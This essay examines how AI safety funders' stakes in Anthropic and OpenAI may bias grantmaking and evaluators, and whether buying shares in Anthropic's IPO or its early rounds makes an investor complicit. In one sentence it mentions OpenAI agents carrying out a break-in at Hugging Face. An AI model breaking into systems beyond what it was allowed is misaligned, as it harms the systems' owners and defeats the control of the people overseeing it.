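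Anthropic has put another 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The board may add 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If it does so after the first such rise, the fund will own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so the fund's value will have more than doubled. In principle, this makes it a stronger mission hedge than ordinary shares. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mainly uses help for workers displaced by AI to illustrate what the fund might pay for, so safety research may get little of the money.

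The OpenAI Foundation's grants depend on OpenAI's value, much as Moskovitz's grants depend partly on Anthropic's value. AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued the Foundation's 26% stake at roughly $220 billion in June.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Most of that will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even a twentieth of the $37 billion would be nearly as much as Coefficient will give to all its causes in 2026.

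### How a stake can bias people who mean well

Suppose a grant officer has $1 million left and two good applications. One group wants to campaign for a halt to frontier AI training, and the other wants to build better tests for dangerous abilities. Sensible people disagree about which would help more. If the officer's foundation owns billions of dollars of Anthropic shares, a halt could wipe out much of its future budget, including money for malaria nets, while better tests would cost it very little. The officer may sincerely find the second application more convincing. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the shares influenced that judgment, and the officer might not know either.

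Giving the shares to a nonprofit therefore solves only part of the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally when Anthropic grows, but they still have more money to give away.

Grant recipients can change their work to suit a funder without being asked. A researcher who needs her grant renewed may soften a paragraph about a lab her funder partly owns, or study a different lab. If she already thinks Anthropic is the most careful lab, she may accept its explanations more readily than OpenAI's, and so criticise OpenAI more harshly without writing anything false.

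An Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their equity to charity argues that shares are a minor source of bias compared with friends, colleagues and a prestigious job. That may well be true, but the same people often have all of these ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient's grants.

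### Who depends on this money, and on what terms

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compared several groups' rules in March 2026. Transformer has an interest in the subject too. It discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Longview Philanthropy, another large safety funder.

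| Group | Rule on money from labs and their staff | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests frontier models | Takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 |
| Transluce, which evaluates AI systems | May take both, but publishes the proportions and gives funders no editorial control | Anthropic employees gave 32% of its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI employees 6% |
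| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large labs | Receives that money directly |
| Tarbell Center, which supports journalism | Takes no corporate money from frontier labs and currently none from their employees | Longview and Coefficient, as above |
| Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy | No published policy on donations from lab staff | Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half its operating revenue in 2022–2023 |
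| SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices | No published conflict policy | Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher advises it |

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the figures for Transluce, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives those for SaferAI, the Center for AI Safety and METR's predecessor. Two other safety research groups, FAR AI and MIRI, also had no published policy on donations from lab staff.

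The strictest rules in the table apply to labs and their employees. The groups don't mention foundations or private donors who own lab shares when they describe these rules. Tarbell would turn down $1,000 from a junior Anthropic engineer, but its rule doesn't address grants from someone with billions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

Redwood Research, which tests methods for controlling AI systems, relies mainly on one funder, Coefficient. It reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million, about 12 years of spending at the 2024 rate. Although Coefficient has a financial link to OpenAI's closest rival, OpenAI later chose Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

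Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the twelve evaluation groups in the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. If two connected groups both approve a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

### Has the money changed anyone's judgement?

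Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal could reflect that motive, or a sincere belief that protests don't work or that the group would spend the money badly. A record of what Coefficient funded before its main donors owned Anthropic shares would be better evidence than any single refusal.

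Bass complains of nearly the opposite bias. He argues that Anthropic's success funds groups that exaggerate the danger of AI, and that METR can't judge Anthropic independently because its funders depend on the company. The two complaints are compatible, since a group could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while judging Anthropic too leniently. But Bass doesn't point to a METR finding that was wrong, and METR says it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

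SaferAI is the best documented case of a funded group criticising a lab its funder partly owns. It has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and later to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain if Tallinn's money buys favourable treatment. Anthropic still ranked first, which might be because it has the best practices or because SaferAI would have marked another lab down further for the same faults. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR has also questioned the methodology of risk reports.

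Tallinn and Moskovitz have both publicly called for the labs to slow down, which is good evidence that their stakes don't stop them from criticizing the labs. It is weaker evidence that a grantee with six months of money left would feel as free to do so.

### What drug trials and tobacco reviews suggest

Nobody seems to have measured how funding affects verdicts on AI labs, but medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Flaws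 that the usual quality checks detect didn't explain the gap. It may come from subtler choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) found a far larger gap among 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Article quality did not explain the difference.

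Reviewing studies leaves more room for judgement than running a trial, because the reviewer chooses which studies to trust and how to summarize them. Rating a lab's safety practices leaves at least as much room. Counting how often a model completes a dangerous task leaves less, though someone still has to choose the tasks and decide what score is acceptable.

Tobacco companies, however, wanted to protect their product and could choose authors who already agreed with them. The AI safety donors want AI to be safer, and they usually give evaluators general donations rather than paying for a particular verdict. A gap as large as the tobacco one therefore seems unlikely. A gap closer to the drug figure is possible, especially where one funder supplies most of a group's budget, but that is a guess. Part of any gap would come from funders choosing people who already share their views, and full disclosure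 wouldn't remove that part.

### What would reduce the conflict

Selling the shares early is the most complete remedy, but also the most expensive. If Bass's figures are right, selling them for $500 million in early 2025 would have cost the couple's charitable giving about $7 billion in later gains, more than three times what Coefficient will give away this year. A funder could instead announce that it will sell a tenth of its stake every quarter, regardless of the news. This would keep part of the hedge, and nobody could suspect the funder of opposing a law so that it could sell at a better price first.

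A blind trust, whose manager invests without telling the owner what it holds, would do little at first to reduce a funder's conflict of interest. A donor who puts in only Anthropic shares knows what the trust owns until the manager has had time to sell them. Recusal works better for personal ties, since Coefficient could keep anyone who recently worked at a lab, or whose partner works there, away from grants that affect that lab. But recusal can't deal with the funder's own shares, because all staff work for the same foundation.

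Disclosure takes little effort, and Transluce's figures are one example of it. Readers who know that Anthropic employees gave a third of a group's revenue can treat its praise of Anthropic with more caution, though they still won't know how much caution is right. Disclosure also doesn't help a researcher who has already dropped an awkward project. Paying several years of a grant in advance might help her more, because she could publish the awkward finding before she next needed the funder's approval.

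More donors would also help, provided their wealth doesn't all come from the same place. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that safety funding is concentrated in it and Good Ventures, and it wants others to correct its blind spots. But the most likely new donors are Anthropic employees. If a group replaced one Coefficient grant with a hundred gifts from them, it would be less vulnerable to losing any one person's approval, but its funding would depend more on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the groups most likely to do the reviewing.

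Public money would avoid this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. If every lab paid a levy and a public body distributed the money, labs could not choose or drop their own evaluators. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that public AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Evaluators also need access to unreleased models, and labs mostly give it voluntarily, so even METR, which has strict rules about money, has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

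## Whether buying lab shares funds the lab and makes the buyer complicit

Safety donors have AI profits to give away only because labs have become so valuable. If buying shares helps a lab grow, some of what these donors give goes to reducing a danger that their purchases increased. How much a purchase helps the lab depends mostly on when it happens.

Suppose the teacher puts her $10,000 into Anthropic's public offering in November 2026. Her brother put the same amount into the company's first private round in May 2021, and her neighbour buys $10,000 of shares on the stock exchange a week after the listing.

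### Where the three buyers' money went

All of the brother's $10,000 went to Anthropic, as part of the $124 million it raised in that round. Nearly all of the teacher's did too. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 and sold most of the base offering itself, and Anthropic raised more through two further sales that closed with it:

| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | Raised ($ billions) | Who received the money |
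|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the base offering | 956 | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares in the base offering | 24 | 2.0 | The holders |
| Extra shares bought by the underwriters (the banks running the sale) | 147 | 12.2 | Anthropic |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 | 26.0 | Anthropic |

About 98% of the shares sold to the public in Anthropic's IPO were new, so if a teacher bought $10,000 of them, roughly $9,800 reached the company before fees. The rest went to existing holders, apparently the seven founders, who each sold about $280 million of stock according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the teacher's neighbour bought shares from another investor, that investor received the money and Anthropic got none of it.

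Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the $119.5 billion total. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this. Google's $10 billion purchase cut its promised financing from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards its earlier promise in the same way. Anthropic got the $12.5 billion sooner and without having to meet the original conditions.

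The stated purpose is general corporate spending, including computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. All three also own Anthropic shares, so some of the teacher's money will go to her fellow shareholders.

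Anthropic was not short of cash before the listing. In October it had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, nearly twice the $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year. But that cash and the proceeds of the offering together cover only a little over half of its commitments up to 2030. As Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the rest has to come mainly from customers, who can leave at any time. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its computing around unusually low growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. With more cash, a company that plans this way can safely order more chips, so the offering as a whole probably lets Anthropic build more.

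### How much one order adds

But the teacher's order may not have made a difference. A week before the listing, investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). By 16 November, orders were close to seven times the supply, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (2026). If she hadn't ordered any shares, the banks would have given her 120 to somebody else.

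Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, thinks such figures mean almost nothing, because orders aren't binding and big investors ask for far more than they want, expecting to get only a fraction. He says he once bid for all of Facebook's offering. Six times the planned offering was about $386 billion. But even if two thirds of that was padding, the remaining $129 billion or so was more than the $93.5 billion the public offering eventually raised. The prices people paid once trading began are better evidence of demand. Many hedge funds that had missed out paid $111.50 a share at the open, a third more than the teacher did, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

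Investors' combined orders did affect how much Anthropic raised. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, or at most $64 billion. A day later, the base offering was 980 million shares at $83, which raised $17 billion more than that maximum. Companies often set a low initial price range on purpose, so strong orders may not explain the whole increase.

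The teacher's order therefore had a tiny chance of raising the share price. If the banks add $1 to the price for every extra $50 billion of orders, her $10,000 had a one in five million chance of causing a $1 increase. An extra $1 a share brings Anthropic about $1.1 billion, so her order added about $220 on average. If the banks add $1 for every extra $10 billion instead, her order added about $1,100. Only the banks know how they set the price, but under either assumption, most of her $10,000 replaced money that someone else would have paid.

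### What a higher share price does for the lab

The neighbour can help Anthropic only by pushing up its share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later and to pay staff in shares. The effect on pay matters a good deal because much of the pay in AI is in stock. Dina reports that early Anthropic staff have sold $25 billion of their shares.

Suppose his $10,000 purchase permanently raises Anthropic's total value by $10,000. This is a generous assumption, because the cost of capital formula predicts only a small effect. If Anthropic later raises money by selling new shares equal to 5% of the company, it gets about $500 more. If it pays staff 2% of the company in shares each year, each year's shares are worth $200 more. His purchase could then help about as much as the teacher's. But if other investors respond to the higher price by selling, both the $500 and the $200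 fall towards zero.

Reports of Anthropic's total value differ because they count different numbers of shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts it at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $1.1 trillion with the price at $85, which implies about 13 billion. The lower count probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Using the higher count, the 8.5% fall on the second day of trading reduced Anthropic's value by about $150 billion. Nobody could detect the effect of what the neighbour did among changes that large.

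Buying one lab's shares may benefit other labs too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes the listing as a benchmark for a possible OpenAI listing. If enthusiasm for Anthropic raises the price investors will pay for OpenAI, someone who bought Anthropic shares to support the more careful lab has also helped its closest rival. Large profits for early backers also attract new investors to the next AI start-up.

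### Whether others would have funded Anthropic's first rounds

Replaceability is the claim that an investor who stays out makes no difference because another investor would take their place. This is nearly true for the neighbour and mostly true for the teacher. It is much harder to establish for the brother, because nobody published an order book in 2021 showing how much other investors wanted to buy.

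Some evidence suggests that other investors were ready. Jaan Tallinn has an interest in believing that Anthropic could have raised the money without him, but one of his critics conceded that venture capital firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway. Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest, and the round still closed. If there was an 80% chance that someone else would have replaced the brother's $10,000, he added $2,000 on average, which is several times as much as the teacher probably did.

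The case is weaker for FTX's $500 million, since all the other investors in the second round together put in only $80 million, and ChatGPT was still months from release. Even two years later, according to Dina, investors at the venture firm Bessemer warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of their money, though they invested anyway. If there was an even chance of finding another $500 million that spring, FTX added $250 million on average, twice as much as the first round. A replacement investor might also have come later or insisted on more control.

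Defenders of the replaceability argument tend to leave out where the displaced investor's money goes. If the brother takes a venture capitalist's place in the round, the venture capitalist still has $10,000 and may invest it in another AI lab. The brother has then replaced a careless investor's money at Anthropic, but the AI industry as a whole has $10,000 more than it would have had. Displacement slows AI down only if the displaced investor stops investing in AI altogether.

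### Complicity as contribution

A shareholder can be complicit only if the lab does something wrong. Those who think Anthropic makes AI safer on balance will deny that it does anything wrong. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that humanity may not survive the result. If he is right, these companies wrong everyone by exposing them to grave danger, even if catastrophe never happens.

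Philosophers disagree about what makes someone share in another's wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity requires a causal contribution to the wrong. How much blame the contributor deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she acted, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Her contribution counts even if it proved unnecessary, as long as it might have been necessary. Someone who knowingly gives a burglar a crowbar is complicit even if the burglar turns out to have brought another one.

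On this account, the brother bears the most responsibility because he knew what the money was for and supplied it when Anthropic had little other funding. The teacher supplied about one twelve-millionth of the money Anthropic kept, and others would have replaced most of that contribution. The neighbour gave Anthropic no money but may have slightly affected the share price.

A small contribution to a huge harm can still matter, however. Suppose, for illustration, that the $117 billion causes $1 trillion of expected harm by speeding up a dangerous technology. Each dollar then causes about $8.50 of harm on average, and the teacher's $220 causes about $1,900. She can't dismiss that just because Anthropic is enormous. But if Anthropic takes the place of less careful labs, the money could cause no net harm, or even reduce it. Whether Anthropic adds to the danger or displaces less careful labs affects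 the answer far more than any detail of how the offering worked.

### Complicity as taking part

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that someone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, even if their participation makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Each crew joined in destroying the city, though so many planes took part that no single crew could have saved it by staying home.

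For Kutz, then, why the three people bought their shares matters more than when they did. If the brother wanted to help Anthropic build powerful models, he joined the project, and the fact that someone else would have paid does not excuse him. The same goes for a neighbour who buys out of enthusiasm for the company, though Anthropic never receives his money. If the neighbour only expects the price to rise, he is closer to someone betting on a project than to someone taking part in it. A nun who buys the minimum number of shares to file a critical proposal is working against part of what the company does.

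By this reasoning, a safety-motivated investor who believes in a lab's mission takes part in it more fully than a hedge fund that would sell tomorrow for a small profit, and so shares more of the responsibility if the lab turns out to be reckless. The investor could reply that he invested only to make the lab safer. That reply is stronger if he can point to something he did to that end, which Anthropic's early investors have had trouble doing.

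I think neither account is sufficient alone. Under Lepora and Goodin's, the neighbour bears almost no blame however much he cheers the lab on, while under Kutz's he could be blamed for a purchase that changed nothing. Under both, though, the brother's investment is a serious matter if the lab is doing wrong.

### Profit, reputation and index funds

People can also object to profiting from a wrong, whether or not the owner helped cause it. At the $1 billion valuation Dai recalled, the brother's $10,000 would have grown to as much as $15 million by the listing, before dilution from later share sales. Giving the gains away answers this objection, but it doesn't undo what his money paid for in 2021. An owner who keeps the shares also has a reason to hope the lab's plans succeed, even if she thinks they are dangerous.

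An investor with a good name can also help a lab by improving its reputation, as Tallinn may have done, whatever the size of the investment. But the teacher and her neighbour are among a huge number of anonymous shareholders, so they don't help Anthropic's reputation unless they tell people they own shares.

The teacher owned shares in AI companies through her funds long before she thought about Anthropic. Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia have for years made up more than a tenth of the S&P 500 index. If her $500,000 of funds follow the market, more than $50,000 of it is in those three companies, five times what she agonised over putting into Anthropic. Funds that track an index containing Anthropic will have to buy its shares. If Anthropic made up 1.5% of such an index, she would own $7,500 of it without choosing to buy it.

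Her index funds mostly buy existing shares, so her causal contribution is about as small as her neighbour's. She is even less involved on Kutz's account, because she chose to own the whole market, not to support any one company. She could still move to a fund that leaves out AI companies. That would make her portfolio somewhat less diversified and barely affect the labs' finances, so the best reason to do it is that she doesn't want to profit from them. It would be odd, though, to refuse Anthropic shares for that reason and keep the $50,000.

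### The case for holding shares

The case for holding, sometimes put as "someone will own it, so better us", has three premises:

1. Somebody will own these shares, and the lab will have about the same amount of money, whatever she does.
2. She will use the votes or the profits better than the other owner would.
3. Owning the shares won't help the lab in some other way or make her a worse judge of it.

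The first premise is true of trades on the stock exchange and roughly true of a popular public offering. It is most doubtful for a young lab's early funding rounds, when the lab is also most likely to listen to an investor.

The founders have a majority of the votes at Anthropic, so the second premise has to depend on what she does with the profits, not on voting. But she could donate the profits from any investment, so this is a reason to own lab shares in particular only if they earn more than the alternatives or pay off when donations are most useful.

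### The case for staying out

Opponents of buying shares mostly dispute the third premise, arguing that a purchase endorses the lab. An investor can weaken the endorsement by publishing her doubts when she buys, but many people will remember that she invested and forget what she wrote.

They also use the argument that Tallinn called fair, that an investor should choose a policy for everyone who reasons similarly. A shared policy of staying out would have made a great difference in Anthropic's first two rounds, when sympathetic investors supplied most of the money. It would have made very little difference in the public offering, because if safety-motivated investors bought 2% of the shares, they paid about $1.9 billion, and other buyers had ordered many times that amount. The argument was therefore a good reason to stay out in 2021 but is a poor one now, even for people who accept that their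 choices are linked.

The remaining argument is that a stake biases its owner's judgement, as it might a grant officer's. An owner can limit this by keeping the stake small. The teacher's $10,000 is 2% of her savings, while an early backer may have most of his wealth in one lab. A larger stake would do more good by giving her more to donate, but it would also be more likely to mislead her.

### Whether Bengio's advice applies to owners

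In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs. He writes that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he told himself that the risks were remote and that others would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT was released, he found that too hard to keep believing.

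This part of the letter applies fairly well to owners. A shareholder with millions of dollars at stake has an obvious motive to believe that the risks are remote. But she can sell in a minute without giving up her colleagues or her career, so she has less need to talk herself into staying than an employee does.

Leaving a lab has a quite different effect from selling its shares, because researchers are harder to replace than shareholders. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, so his work moved from a lab to one of its outside critics. A shareholder comes closest to this by selling her shares and giving the proceeds to a group like METR.

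The usual objection to Bengio's advice is also weaker for owners. The objection is that if every cautious researcher leaves a lab, the people who remain may be less careful, and nobody inside will notice a dangerous result or argue for delay. A cautious shareholder has almost no influence over Anthropic to give up by selling her stock. But an investor with a board seat or a close relationship with the founders would lose more influence by leaving, so the objection applies to that investor much as it does to a researcher.

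Bengio's old excuse was that other people would solve the problem. A shareholder can make a similar excuse, that other people would buy the shares if she didn't. This is usually true, but it also gives her a convenient reason to buy. Before buying, she could list what the lab would have to do to make her sell, and give the list to a friend who owns no AI shares.
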